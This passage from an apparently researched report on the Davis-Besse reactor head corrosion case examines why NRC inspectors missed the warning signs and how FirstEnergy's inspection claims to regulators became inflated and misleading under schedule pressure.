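### Why the NRC's inspectors did not pursue the signs

The NRC's resident inspectors knew about most of these problems by April 2000. Between February and September 1999, they discussed the leakage and its effects in five consecutive inspection reports. In the last one, they noted that the source of the rust was still unknown and that the plant intended to look for it during the next outage, but the NRC did not check whether the plant did.

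The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not act on the warning signs partly because unidentified leakage stayed below the legal limit of 1 gallon a minute. The ban on leakage through the pressure boundary was hard to enforce while nobody knew where the coolant was coming from. The commission's regional officials also found the plant's explanations plausible.

The inspectors had received no training on boric acid corrosion or nozzle cracking. The senior resident inspector told the task force that he had known in April 2000 about boric acid on the head. He remembered white crystals, but not many, and did not follow up or tell his supervisor. The previous year he had reviewed the plant's corrosion programme favourably after the damage to the valve, and he trusted staff to deal with the deposits.

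A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of the rust-coloured deposits. The inspector told GAO that he could not remember it but had no reason to doubt the official, and that he would not have considered the condition significant at the time.

The NRC was also short of staff. From November 1998 to October 1999 Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. The agency spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the region. The regional post of senior project engineer for the plant was vacant during both the 1998 and 2000 outages. Three other sites in the region had reactors in long shutdowns and took up much of the managers' attention.

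The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so the plant seemed to need less attention. In April 2000, during the refuelling outage, the agency introduced a new system that graded plants by colour, and Davis-Besse received only green, the best grade. Unidentified leakage above 0.5 gallon a minute would have lowered that grade and prompted an extra inspection, but leakage had peaked at 0.8 the year before. The new system also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. GAO found that later reports did not discuss the leakage, boric acid or rust.

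The NRC had another chance in February 2001, when a team inspected how the plant corrected its problems. The team chose which condition reports to examine from a list of short summaries. The summary for the most alarming report from 2000 mentioned boric acid leaking from the openings around the head, but not its colour or the estimated 15 gallons. The team did not select that report, and nobody in the regional office suggested looking at the leakage.

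The NRC had a procedure for inspecting boric acid programmes, but its inspectors had used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The agency cancelled it on 17 September 2001, about six weeks after issuing Bulletin 2001-01.

The staff shortage probably mattered less than the lack of training. GAO doubted that inspectors would have followed up on the signs even if every post had been filled. The senior resident inspector already had the essential information but did not recognise its importance, and colleagues with the same training might well have missed it too.

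### What the investigations concluded

FirstEnergy's two root cause analyses, both dated August 2002, covered the corrosion and the company's failure to notice it. The company had already told the NRC that leaking flanges might have added to the corrosion from the cracked nozzle. GAO reported that FirstEnergy also listed management and human performance failures among the causes.

The NRC's task force concluded that the damage "was preventable". It blamed the plant for neglecting safety problems, and the NRC for failing to put together what its own staff knew. It also criticised the plant, the NRC and the industry for not learning from earlier leaks and corrosion. The task force believed that the plant should have learned enough from the corroded valve to discover the damage to the head by the spring of 2000, but said only that focused NRC inspections might have found it.

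Some of the plant's engineers did not know about the industry's 1993 analysis of how a leaking nozzle could corrode the head. One told the task force he had never read it. The engineer who wrote the 1996 condition report said engineering staff had not known that red deposits indicated corroding steel. The task force considered this inconsistent with what he had written at the time.

The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, investigated the agency's oversight of the April 2000 outage, and the NRC (2003) released his report on 21 October 2003. According to GAO, he identified poor communication as a primary factor. Senior regional managers were largely unaware of the repeated reports of boric acid leakage, and headquarters had not stressed to the regions the importance of its notices about corrosion and cracking. The branch chief whose staff oversaw the head inspection in 2000 said he had not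 known about the leakage, the fouled coolers or the clogged filters. However, a different branch chief in the same region had noted the symptoms in his logbook for about three years, and told the task force that he normally raised most such matters at the daily staff meeting.

In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) agreed on behalf of the NRC's staff that the agency's programmes needed improvement. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, Bell (2004) wrote that this reply had noted "an institutional failure on the part of the NRC". But in a letter that spring about GAO's draft report, NRC (2004) objected that GAO had not given a balanced view of its actions. GAO still concluded in the final version that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion.

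## How the inspection record changed on its way to the NRC

Plant staff had recorded fairly plainly how little of the reactor head they could inspect. On 27 June 2001, five weeks before the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, Geisen approved an internal memorandum acknowledging that boric acid had prevented a detailed inspection of the nozzles in 2000. Yet by the end of October, FirstEnergy had told the NRC that its last three inspections together covered the whole head.

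The account changed in stages, through letters, a conference call, slides, photographs and videotapes. The fullest sources are the Sixth Circuit's 2010 opinion and the government's brief in the same appeal, Cruden, Ballantine and colleagues' *Answering Brief for the United States*. Both lean towards the prosecution, since the government's lawyers were arguing its case and the court had to read the trial evidence in the light most favourable to it. But nobody disputes what FirstEnergy wrote. Geisen admitted at his trial that he had helped give the NRC false and incomplete information, and denied only that he had known it was false or incomplete at the time or had meant to mislead.

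### The first letter

Three people prepared FirstEnergy's answer about past inspections. Siemaszko reviewed the tapes and supplied the text, the contractor Rodney Cook put the letter together, and Goyal checked it. In his first draft, Siemaszko wrote that the plant had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles in 2000. Goyal questioned the figure because so much boric acid had been visible on top of the head, and Siemaszko changed it to a "majority" of the nozzles. When Cook asked what "majority" meant, Siemaszko told him 90 percent, and Goyal objected again.

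All three versions were wrong. An NRC inspector who later reviewed the tapes could make out only 23 of the 69 nozzles in the 2000 footage, so even "majority" was an overstatement.

Part of the exchange survives in *Serial 2731 8-23-01 Prasoon's comments and resolution* (Cook, 2001), an email of 23 August in which Cook listed Goyal's comments on a draft with his own replies. Cook accepted Goyal's correction about the type of inspection the plant had done in 1998, but kept the statement that staff had inspected about 90 percent of the nozzles in 2000. He rejected a sentence promising extra tests on any nozzle that a camera could not fully view, writing "I left this out" and referring to reasons he had given in an earlier email.

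The revised draft, which Cook (2001) circulated as *Serial 2731* that same morning, also omits a second promise from the earlier version, that FirstEnergy would do a volumetric examination wherever a crew could not see the head. Such an examination tests the metal itself, for instance with ultrasound. Twelve days earlier, Goyal had emailed Geisen and others that he wanted every nozzle tested this way "even if we do not commit to NRC". From the two promises, a reader at the NRC would have understood that the camera might not reach every nozzle. Geisen later testified that when he approved the letter, he had pictured a visual inspection, with other tests where the view was blocked, which is close to the sentence Cook had left out.

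FirstEnergy sent the letter on 4 September. It apparently contained no percentage, since Cruden and colleagues list the incomplete coverage in 1998 and 2000 among the facts the letter omitted. FirstEnergy seems to have responded to Goyal's objections by removing the number rather than lowering it. The company told the NRC that there had been "some accumulation" of boric acid in 2000, but did not mention the lava-like flow, the crowbars or the deposits still on the head at restart. It also assured the NRC that old deposits would not compromise the next inspection.

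Every serial letter had a cover page, called a green sheet, that listed the employees who had contributed to or reviewed the letter and gave each of them space to sign and date. Goyal testified that he was uncomfortable signing the sheet for this letter because the letter misrepresented how thorough the inspections and cleaning had been. He eventually signed, and his signature looked like any other approval.

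Geisen signed the same sheet on 28 August for himself and on 30 August for his supervisor, Steve Moffitt, the director of technical services. He testified that he had read the passages on plant design to make sure they "sounded right" and had checked that the appropriate people on his staff had signed. The draft also has an oath page for Guy Campbell, the vice president in charge of the plant. Relying on those signatures, Campbell was to swear that the contents were true to the best of his "knowledge, information and belief".

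NRC staff found the letter incomplete and confusing, especially about the extent of past inspections. On 28 September Brian Sheron, the official in charge of responses to the bulletin, phoned Campbell. He said FirstEnergy needed to better justify its belief that Davis-Besse had no cracks, or it would face an order to shut down in December.

### From every nozzle to 45 of 69

Campbell set up a conference call with the NRC's staff for 3 October. During the call Geisen told them that the plant had inspected 100 percent of the head and that boric acid had obstructed the view of only five or six nozzles.

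On 11 October FirstEnergy's managers briefed the NRC commissioners' technical assistants, using slides they had settled the day before. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *David Geisen; Order Prohibiting Involvement in NRC-Licensed Activities (Effective Immediately)* (2006) quotes the slides and letters at length, including a draft of the slides. An NRC licensing board later set the order aside, so its accusations against Geisen need caution. In the draft, FirstEnergy acknowledged that boric acid had blocked the view of some nozzles in 2000, and cited tapes from all three outages as evidence that there had been no earlier leaks in the hidden area.

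In the finished slide, FirstEnergy claimed that recordings from 1998 or 2000 showed "all" the nozzles to be free of the popcorn-like deposits found at Oconee. The managers had removed the references to the obstruction and to the 1996 tape, the only one on which the hidden nozzles might have been visible.

Back in Ohio, Geisen went over the details with his staff. According to Moffitt, Geisen then reported that the slide was wrong, because the claim to have inspected everything depended on the 1996 inspection. The two men decided to correct the error in later submissions.

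FirstEnergy first gave figures in its letter of 17 October. It wrote that its staff had viewed 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000, and that 19 nozzles had been out of sight in both 1998 and 2000. Those 19 were all the nozzles missed in 1998, so the 2000 inspection had not revealed any of them. By FirstEnergy's own figures, the slide from six days earlier had been wrong about 19 nozzles. Boric acid had hidden 24 nozzles in 2000, not the five or six that Geisen had mentioned on the phone.

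These figures put a great deal of weight on 1996. FirstEnergy had not mentioned that inspection in its first letter, which was reasonable, because the bulletin asked only about the previous four years. Now the 1996 tape was the company's only evidence for at least 15 nozzles. (FirstEnergy set aside four others at the centre of the head, on the ground that a crack there might not produce a visible leak.)

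The letter included a table of results for each nozzle in 1998 and 2000. Geisen had told Siemaszko to add 1996, but Siemaszko had not seen the head that year and had to rely on other people. The table therefore covered 1996 only in a footnote. In it, FirstEnergy claimed that staff had inspected the entire head but could not match the pictures to particular nozzles because the tape had no narration giving the camera's position. Goyal had in fact narrated the camera's position on the tape.

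Melvin Holmberg, an NRC inspector, later reviewed all the tapes for the agency's investigation and identified which nozzles they showed. The table below compares his results, as reported by the Sixth Circuit and Cruden and colleagues, with FirstEnergy's figures.

| Refuelling outage | Nozzles FirstEnergy said it had viewed (of 69) | Nozzles visible on later review | Nozzles open to a qualified visual examination |
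|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

FirstEnergy never defined "viewed" and, as the court noted, did not distinguish it in the letter from a qualified visual examination, which the NRC had said it needed. On the most generous reading, staff had viewed a nozzle if any part of it appeared on the screen. That would explain much of the difference between FirstEnergy's figures and the last column, but the figures were too high even by this looser standard, by 14 nozzles in 1996, 7 in 1998 and 22 in 2000.

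FirstEnergy might have counted nozzles that someone saw but did not record. The table entry "no leak observed" meant that the inspection had been satisfactory and needed no video record. This cannot explain the 1996 count, because Goyal taped his whole inspection. For the later years, the NRC would have had only someone's memory of a nozzle, with nothing to check it against.

On 24 October Geisen and his colleagues returned to NRC headquarters and assured the agency in slides that the 1996 inspection had covered all but four nozzles. According to the indictment, they also repeated the 11 October sentence about verifying every nozzle, adding 1996 to the list of recordings.

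### The photographs and the tapes

FirstEnergy sent two letters on 30 October. In one, it repeated the nozzle table and the claim of a "whole head visual inspection", and relied on both for a risk analysis. The other contained still pictures from the tapes. Geisen had asked Siemaszko for "representative" images and wrote the captions himself.

He described the head in 1996 as "relatively clean" and the 1998 pictures as representative of its condition during that outage. Allen Hiser, the NRC branch chief who reviewed responses to the bulletin, testified that the pictures did not show the large piles of boric acid he later saw on the tapes. A picture of nozzle 19 from 2000 did show a build-up in the background. Geisen's caption described the picture as showing the extent of the deposits, but prosecutors pointed to other images from the same outage that showed much more build-up.

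One picture from 1996 showed a pile of boric acid at the top of the head. Geisen wrote in the caption that cleaning could not remove the pile because of its location, but that it had been "verified to not be active or wet" and so did not threaten the steel. According to the indictment, nobody had done anything in 1996 to verify this. Geisen told NRC investigators that he got the information from Edward Chimahusky, an engineer at the plant. Chimahusky testified that nobody had consulted him and that he had inspected only the flanges, above the insulation. At his trial, Geisen said the caption came from a conversation with Siemaszko, who had been recalling a conversation with somebody else. Goyal, who had inspected the head in 1996, testified that nobody asked him about the pictures or the captions.

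In its 2006 order, the NRC also alleged that many of the pictures were labeled with the wrong nozzle number and that several were relabeled copies of other pictures. If that is right, the selection of pictures made the inspections look more extensive, as well as making the head look cleaner.

The NRC's staff still wanted more information. On 1 November FirstEnergy sent another letter repeating that the entire head had been visible in 1996. On the evening of 8 November Geisen took the tapes to the NRC's staff and showed them excerpts, holding the remote control himself. Hiser recalled that Geisen would play a minute or five minutes, then fast-forward to another place. Geisen showed parts of the 1996 and 1998 tapes but nothing from 2000. According to Hiser, he said that the 2000 tape was "even worse" and that he would not bother to show it.

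Hiser said that in retrospect the staff had seen "the good portions". When he watched the tapes in full in 2002, he saw much more boric acid than he had expected. But Geisen had not seemed to him to be hiding anything in 2001, and Hiser could not say whether Geisen had skipped the bad parts on purpose. Geisen testified that he had played the whole 1996 tape. Both men agreed that Geisen could not explain what the pictures showed, and Geisen arranged for Siemaszko to go through the tapes with the staff on 14 November.

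The remark about the 2000 tape is evidence against any simple story of concealment, because the NRC's staff learned from it that the same collection of tapes included worse footage from the most recent inspection. Geisen took the tapes with him when he left.

### How the statements went wrong

FirstEnergy claimed a much more complete inspection in 1996 than Goyal, who had done it, had reported. Goyal estimated that he had inspected 50 to 60 percent of the surface. In its letter of 17 October, FirstEnergy claimed that 65 of 69 nozzles, or 94 percent, had been inspected, and in a footnote to the same letter it claimed the entire head. In the letter with the photographs, it claimed 100 percent of the nozzles. It also told the NRC that staff had followed the plant's boric acid procedure in all three outages, although Goyal had written in 1996 that they could not fully carry it out. Anyone comparing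 the letters with his condition report could have found these errors in a few minutes. Goyal testified that he had also told Siemaszko, while FirstEnergy was preparing its responses, that he had not inspected every nozzle.

Other statements were misleading because FirstEnergy described an inspection without saying what had obstructed it. In its first letter, the company told the NRC that the insulation did not interfere with the view. It did not mention that the plant still lacked larger access openings, even though a committee that Geisen attended had again postponed adding them in September 2000.

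On 9 November, Geisen gave a different explanation to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the Commission. He said the view on the 1998 and 2000 tapes was poor because the camera had been pointing upwards at the structure above the head. That was at least partly true of the 1998 tape, but in 2000 the deposits themselves had blocked the camera. An expert who heard only about the camera angle would have had no reason to worry about deposits on the steel.

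The plant also came to present its guess about the source of the boric acid as fact. In April 2000 staff had thought it only highly probable that the flange above nozzle 3 was leaking. In a draft of August 2001, Cook wrote that the deposits beneath that flange gave "confidence" that it was the source, and no longer mentioned the flange's clean vertical faces. By 17 October FirstEnergy was telling the NRC that the deposits that hid nozzles in 2000 were "clearly attributable" to leaking flanges. Nobody had inspected the head again in the meantime, so the added certainty came entirely from rewriting.

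The nozzle table listed "flange leak evident" for each of the 24 nozzles that boric acid had hidden in 2000, although the plant had found only five leaking flanges in that outage. This entry gave a harmless explanation for the acid, but inspectors could not see whether these nozzles leaked, and an honest entry would have been "not visible".

One of the photograph captions was similarly circular. FirstEnergy's consultants, Structural Integrity Associates, had calculated whether the tight fit around each nozzle would open enough during operation to let a leak reach the surface. They found that it would at 65 nozzles but could not be sure about nozzles 1 to 4, at the centre. Geisen used this as further proof that the boric acid piled at the top of the head had come from the flanges. But the calculation could not establish that those four nozzles were sound, and FirstEnergy was also using it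 to excuse not having inspected them.

FirstEnergy misled the NRC with largely genuine material by choosing which photographs and stretches of tape to show. Selective evidence is harder to detect than an inflated number, because a reviewer can examine every picture closely and find nothing wrong. Hiser would have needed the rest of the tape to see what was missing.

Managers twice learned that something they had told the NRC was wrong or out of date and did not correct it straight away. After the 11 October briefing, they waited six days and then replaced a false claim about the 1998 and 2000 inspections with a false claim about the 1996 one. The second time, a colleague emailed Geisen a revised calculation on 15 November in which all 69 nozzles would open a gap, so FirstEnergy no longer had grounds for leaving any of them out of a visual inspection. On 28 November Geisen again told the NRC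 that the 1996 inspection had covered all but the four central nozzles, and did not mention the revision. The next day he presented the revision to the company's own nuclear review board. The three nozzles found in February to have cracks right through the wall were all among the central four.

The internal reviews failed to stop these errors partly because each reviewer relied on someone else. For the crucial 1996 figure, Geisen depended on Siemaszko, and Siemaszko depended on others because he had not been there. Geisen testified that he could not say he had ever spoken to Siemaszko face to face about it. He nevertheless signed or initialled the green sheets for the letters of 17 and 30 October as well. Much of the information the reviewers signed off on had passed from one to the next without an independent check. The courts later considered how much Geisen and Siemaszko knew.

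### What the public could read

FirstEnergy made many of these statements openly. It prepared its letters for the NRC's Document Control Desk under the plant's docket number, and the copy list on the first draft includes a regional administrator, the plant's senior resident inspector and the Utility Radiological Safety Board. The NRC cited the letters of 4 September and 17 October when it asked for more information in its 30 October letter, *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (2001).

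Several of the meetings were open too. Cruden and colleagues describe the slide presentation of 24 October as part of a public meeting, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Status of the Staff's Review* records that the 28 November meeting was also public. The advisory committee's session on 9 November was transcribed. For the 14 November meeting, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2001) directed on a form that the handouts be placed in the public domain as soon as possible.

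The dates when outsiders could first read each document are harder to establish. The NRC's *Supplemental Information in Response to November 28, Meeting* (2002) has a release date of 1 January 2002, two months before anyone found the cavity. The letter with the photographs is probably among the records in *FOIA/PA-2002-0229* (2002), which the NRC released in August 2002 in response to a freedom of information request. The NRC may well have released the letter earlier.

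Much of the evidence behind the statements came out only through the investigations and court cases. Geisen took the tapes back to Ohio. FirstEnergy kept the condition reports, the June memorandum, the green sheets, Goyal's emails and the drafts in which 95 percent became 90 internal. It gave the revised gap calculation to its review board but did not mention it to the NRC on 28 November. The NRC released a first volume of *In the Matter of David Geisen, Exhibits* on 12 November 2009, eight years after the letters.

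While the NRC was making its decision, the public could not see some of the agency's own papers. These included draft orders to shut the plant down, which the NRC released in September 2002 in a later part of the same freedom of information response. The 3 October conference call and the evening with the tapes also seem to have been private working sessions between the company and the NRC staff.

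The case was therefore only partly a failure of confidential reporting, because the main false claims were in formal letters and public slides. A careful outsider who read the letter of 17 October could have noticed that 65 of 69 nozzles is not "the entire head", or questioned the plant's certainty about the nozzles it had not seen. But that reader had no way of finding out that the true count for 2000 was 23, or that only five nozzles had been accessible for a proper examination.

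The confidentiality of the letters better explains why nobody outside the company could test the claims, but that explanation does not apply to the NRC. Its inspectors at the plant had access to condition reports, and its headquarters staff had been in a room with the tapes. FirstEnergy had withheld the most damaging evidence from its letters and slides, but the agency could have asked for it. If the staff had insisted on watching the whole 2000 tape, they would have seen the deposits.

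## How far schedule pressure explains the false statements

FirstEnergy wanted to run Davis-Besse until its next refuelling outage, scheduled for 30 March 2002, and the errors in its letters made that plan look safer than it was. The record partly supports the explanation that managers misled the NRC to protect the schedule. Managers came under heavy pressure in the autumn of 2001 and made their boldest claims then. But an engineer had already overstated the 2000 inspection that August, and the habit of blaming flanges for the boric acid had begun years earlier.

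### What a December shutdown would have cost

In 2000 FirstEnergy had loaded enough fuel to run the plant until the spring of 2002. If it had shut the plant down in December 2001 to inspect the head, it would have had to either shut down again a few months later to refuel, or refuel early and discard fuel with months of use left.

Steve Moffitt, the plant's director of technical services, testified that "December versus April" was much discussed and that the difference in consequences was "quite severe". The Sixth Circuit quoted his reasons. He thought an early outage would disrupt the fuel cycle for decades, so that "you would not be operating at your full tank of gas". He also said that new fuel might not be available, that staff would have to work through Christmas, and that workers would receive more radiation. His other reasons were cost and the plant's "own sense of confidence".

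FirstEnergy gave the NRC a similar list, which the NRC's Inspector General set out in a December 2002 report (attached to an email by the engineer Vinod Arora, *Davis-Besse*, 2013). Company officials warned that an autumn shutdown might affect the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio, and said they were struggling to book the specialised crews and equipment. In November the company's president told a senior NRC official that February would suit the plant better than December because replacement fuel would be available by then. FirstEnergy said it could not get the fuel before 16 February, the date the two sides eventually agreed on. The compromise therefore shortened FirstEnergy's fuel cycle by six weeks but let it avoid a second outage.

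Utilities had once passed most of the cost of a forced shutdown on to their customers, but by 2001 deregulation had shifted more of it to shareholders.

Later figures allow a rough estimate of the price. The parent company spent $35 million on replacement power in the last quarter of 2002 and $52 million in the first quarter of 2003, according to the transcripts of two calls with investors, FirstEnergy's *第一能源 (FE) 2002 Q4 法說會逐字稿* and FirstEnergy's *第一能源 (FE) 2003 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. That is about $0.38 million to $0.58 million a day. If an inspection had kept the plant shut for four weeks, replacement power at those rates would have cost

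28 days × $0.38 million to $0.58 million a day = $11 million to $16 million.

The estimate leaves out the cost of the inspection itself and any wasted fuel, and power prices may have been different a year earlier. Still, it is close to what the company first expected to pay after workers found the cavity. *Financial Impact of Nuclear Power Plants*, a business school case study (Allen, Simko and Cross, 2009), puts that figure at $15 million to $30 million for an outage of two to three months. A December inspection would probably have cost tens of millions of dollars.

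According to Allen and colleagues, the outage lasted 26 months and cost $588.9 million, about 20 to 39 times the projection. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that repairs and replacement power cost about $600 million. According to the Associated Press' *The company expects to have the crippled plant ready for restart*, the damaged plant cost the company $235 million in 2002 alone.

An inspection in December 2001 would also have led to a long and expensive shutdown, because by then acid had eaten through most of the steel beside nozzle 3, even on Exponent's late timeline. It is therefore misleading to say that FirstEnergy risked $600 million to save perhaps $20 million. Some of the $600 million also went on problems unrelated to the head, such as design flaws that regulators found in the cooling system's pumps. The large bill is better seen as the result of not cleaning and inspecting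 the head in earlier outages. Managers who did not know about the cavity would have compared the cost of a December outage with a risk they thought was small.

### Before and after the call of 28 September

In a phone call on 28 September, Brian Sheron raised the prospect of a shutdown order. Engineers and a contractor had drafted the first letter, but the call led managers, above all Geisen, to take a more active part in dealing with the NRC. Geisen later told an NRC investigator that the site vice-president was "very upset" by the call, and that it prompted "all sorts of new work activity". Five days after the call, Geisen told the agency's staff that the plant had inspected the whole head, a stronger claim than any in the first letter.

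The events described so far fit the view that schedule pressure produced the exaggeration, but the earlier record fits it less well. The memorandum that Geisen approved in June 2001 concluded that the nozzle inspection could wait until the 2002 outage. Goyal, who prepared it, calculated that Davis-Besse would need about two and a half more years of operation to reach Oconee's condition. FirstEnergy faced no deadline at that point, because the NRC had not yet asked any plant to inspect by a particular date. In August, weeks before Sheron's call, Siemaszko wrote his draft claiming that the plant had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles.

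Schedule pressure could still have influenced the August draft. Bulletin 2001-01 had come out on 3 August with its date of 31 December, and Siemaszko was writing for a company that wanted to wait until spring. But the exaggeration must have started before the call. Siemaszko had also run the inspection and cleaning he was describing, which could have given him a reason to present them favourably whatever the schedule.

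Plant staff had adopted the flange explanation in the 1990s, long before any request to the NRC depended on it. They also seem to have believed that the nozzles were sound, because they expected older plants to crack first. The NRC told FirstEnergy this attitude amounted to "complete denial", according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. GAO also wrote that FirstEnergy believed the head was safe, but it did not evaluate the company's role because the NRC and the Justice Department were still investigating.

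A sincere belief that the reactor head was safe would not excuse the letters. It might even have made false statements easier to write, since people who are sure of a conclusion may see little harm in making the evidence for it look cleaner than it is.

### How pressure could have produced false statements

Pressure to keep the plant running could have given managers a motive to deceive the NRC. It could also have left them too little time to check their facts, or made them more willing to accept information that suited them.

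Prosecutors relied on motive, and the Sixth Circuit agreed that a rational jury could infer Geisen's intent to deceive from the pressure his superiors had put on the plant's managers, together with his new role in the response. Geisen objected that the government was treating the company's motive as his own, and said he had relied in good faith on colleagues with first-hand knowledge. His objection has some merit. The whole plant faced the same schedule, including Goyal, who kept objecting to the inflated figures, so the pressure makes it more likely that somebody lied but does little to identify who.

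Better evidence comes from cases in which managers had an unwelcome fact in front of them and left it out. Less than two weeks after Sheron's call, they removed the reference to obstructed nozzles from their slides. On 28 November, with a shutdown order already drafted, Geisen did not mention the revised calculation that undercut the company's reason for excluding the four central nozzles. Lack of time cannot account for either omission. Neither proves an intent to deceive, but in both cases FirstEnergy had correct information that the NRC did not receive.

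Haste does explain some of the other errors. FirstEnergy claimed on 11 October to have verified every nozzle, but Geisen acknowledged at trial that Siemaszko had not finished his table of nozzles when the slides for that date were prepared. Geisen also testified that he had no time to prepare before showing the tapes to NRC staff on 8 November.

But haste is a poor explanation for the 1996 figure, which mattered most. FirstEnergy first gave the NRC that figure on 17 October and was still relying on it six weeks later. In that time, staff could have asked Goyal, who still worked at the plant, or watched the tape of his inspection, which cannot have run much longer than the hour the inspection took. According to FirstEnergy's first letter, staff had already reviewed the 1998 and 2000 tapes in May, three months before the NRC asked about them in its bulletin.

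The plant was chronically short of engineers' time. The NRC's task force found that the engineering staff had fallen by 44 percent, from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and that engineering spending had dropped by almost 60 percent after inflation. Staff did not always report problems, because managers often assigned a problem to whoever had raised it. The engineer who coordinated the boric acid programme was also responsible for several of the plant's emergency cooling systems. Eleven of the 21 system engineers had less than three years' experience in the job, and three different engineers had been in charge of the reactor coolant system since 1995.

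This turnover helps explain why Siemaszko had to describe a 1996 inspection he had not seen. The task force did not study the effects of the cuts in much detail, though. A shortage that built up over a decade is also different from the pressure of one deadline.

Earlier schedules had a more direct effect on what FirstEnergy could truthfully tell the NRC. Some staff told the task force that they came to accept leaving boric acid on the head partly because of pressure to finish refuelling outages on time. If the crew had spent longer cleaning the head in 2000, the plant would have had either a good inspection to report or a leak to repair. By the autumn of 2001, an honest answer to the bulletin would have weakened the case for waiting, partly because of the earlier hurry to restart.

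### The pull of convenient information

A preference for convenient information explains more of the record than a plan to deceive or a lack of time does. It explains the years of blaming flanges as well as the months of writing letters. It also fits how FirstEnergy used the 1996 inspection. Geisen testified that he asked Siemaszko to add it to the table because he had realised that the 1998 and 2000 inspections together did not cover the whole head. FirstEnergy needed an inspection to fill the gap, and once it found one, nobody checked the claim against Goyal's own report.

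FirstEnergy's investigators, drawing on more than 120 interviews and about 700 documents, found the same habit in the way the plant handled boric acid. The plant's operator, FENOC, presented their conclusions to the NRC at a meeting in August 2002, in the slides *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002). The investigators concluded that from the mid-1990s managers had concentrated on production and had done the minimum to satisfy the regulations, and that staff had come to assume that problems "were not serious unless they were proven to be". Lew Myers, the chief operating officer, told the same meeting that the plant had often jumped to a first conclusion that was "in many cases production orientated", according to the NRC's transcript, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting* (2002).

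The investigators also looked at pay, and one line in the slides reads, "Monetary incentive program rewards production more than safety at senior levels." This is the most direct evidence that anyone had a personal financial interest in keeping the plant running, but it is weak. FirstEnergy gave no amounts, named no managers, and listed the point among its "other key observations" rather than the root causes. The engineers who wrote the August drafts were not at senior levels. FirstEnergy did promise to give safety more weight in the scheme, so it evidently took the problem seriously.

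All of this evidence has two limitations. The investigators were trying to explain why staff had missed the corrosion, not why the letters were wrong. FirstEnergy also had something to gain from the diagnosis, since it had installed a new senior management team and wanted permission to restart. But it kept to the diagnosis after it got permission. In a later letter, held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, FirstEnergy stood by its 2002 report on management and human performance.

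If this account is right, managers could have given the NRC a false picture without agreeing to lie, just by questioning unfavourable information more closely than favourable information. This does not settle what any one person knew, since someone who avoids checking a convenient claim may strongly suspect that it is false.

### What the other reactors did

Davis-Besse was one of the 12 plants that most concerned the NRC. Five had already found signs of cracking, and the other seven were considered highly susceptible. According to the Inspector General's report, all except D.C. Cook unit 2 and Davis-Besse had either completed satisfactory inspections by 1 November or decided to shut down for them before the end of the year.

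| Plant | Date it could run to | Days past 31 December 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Cook unit 2 | 19 January 2002 | 19 |
| Davis-Besse, as first planned | 30 March 2002 | 89 |
| Davis-Besse, as agreed | 16 February 2002 | 47 |

The other operators' decisions show that it was feasible to inspect most of the plants at risk by the end of the year, despite the shortage of crews and equipment. Their results also made FirstEnergy's confidence harder to defend. On 19 November the NRC told FirstEnergy that all six of the other operating Babcock and Wilcox plants had inspected as the bulletin recommended and found cracks. The agency thought it more than reasonably likely that Davis-Besse had them too, but FirstEnergy kept arguing for a delay.

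Some of the other operators already had outages scheduled before 31 December, so complying cost them much less. Others, like FirstEnergy, had to choose between shutting down early and making a technical argument for waiting. The other operators therefore did not necessarily resist pressure that FirstEnergy gave in to. A fair test would compare Davis-Besse only with plants that faced the same choice and had a similar amount of time left in their fuel cycles.

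Asking for more time was not improper in itself. NRC chairman Richard Meserve stressed this on behalf of the whole Commission in a January 2003 letter, which the agency released with its *Notice to Editors* (2003).

The comparison is even weaker evidence about honesty, because it covers when the plants inspected, not how accurate their letters were. An operator that shut down on time had little need to defend its old inspection records, so mistakes in them would have mattered less and might never have been discovered.

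D.C. Cook is the closest match to Davis-Besse, since its operator also wanted to run past the deadline and the NRC's staff began drafting a shutdown order for it too. But the NRC let D.C. Cook run 19 days past the deadline as credit for time the reactor had been shut down earlier in the year, which the agency could check without relying on accounts of old inspections. FirstEnergy asked for more than four times as long, and its case depended heavily on what its staff had seen on the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000.

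## The risk calculation and what it left out

FirstEnergy used the 1996 inspection to work out how long the plant could safely wait. Its engineers reasoned that the nozzles were clean in 1996, so no crack had begun before May of that year. They also calculated that a crack running around a nozzle would need seven and a half years, at the worst-case rate of growth, to become unsafe. That gave them a date:

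May 1996 + 7.5 years = November 2003.

The outage planned for 30 March 2002 was more than a year and a half earlier, so on this reasoning there was no hurry.

### What depended on the 1996 inspection

The argument works only for nozzles that somebody had seen. Goyal had inspected 50 to 60 percent of the head in 1996, so for the nozzles he had not seen, there was no date from which to count the seven and a half years. A worst-case crack that began more than seven and a half years before 30 March 2002, or before October 1994, would have become unsafe before the outage. FirstEnergy could not easily rely on an older inspection, because one of its own engineers had noted in May 1994 that the videos did not cover the whole head.

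Even a complete inspection would have proved less than FirstEnergy claimed, because a camera can show the deposits from a leak but not a crack that has yet to go through the nozzle wall. The company's investigators later thought the crack in nozzle 3 had started around 1990, although that crack ran lengthwise and FirstEnergy's argument was about cracks running around a nozzle.

FirstEnergy relied on the same inspection again in a risk assessment that it sent to the NRC on 1 November 2001. Three professors of nuclear engineering, John Lee, Thomas Pigford and Gary Was, later reconstructed the calculation as consultants to GAO, in GAO's *Report of the Committee to Review the NRC's Oversight*. FirstEnergy started from 16 leaking nozzles at five other Babcock and Wilcox reactors and assumed that all the leaks had appeared during the last two fuel cycles, of a year and a half each:

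16 leaks ÷ (5 reactors × 2 cycles × 1.5 years) = about 1.1 leaks per reactor per year.

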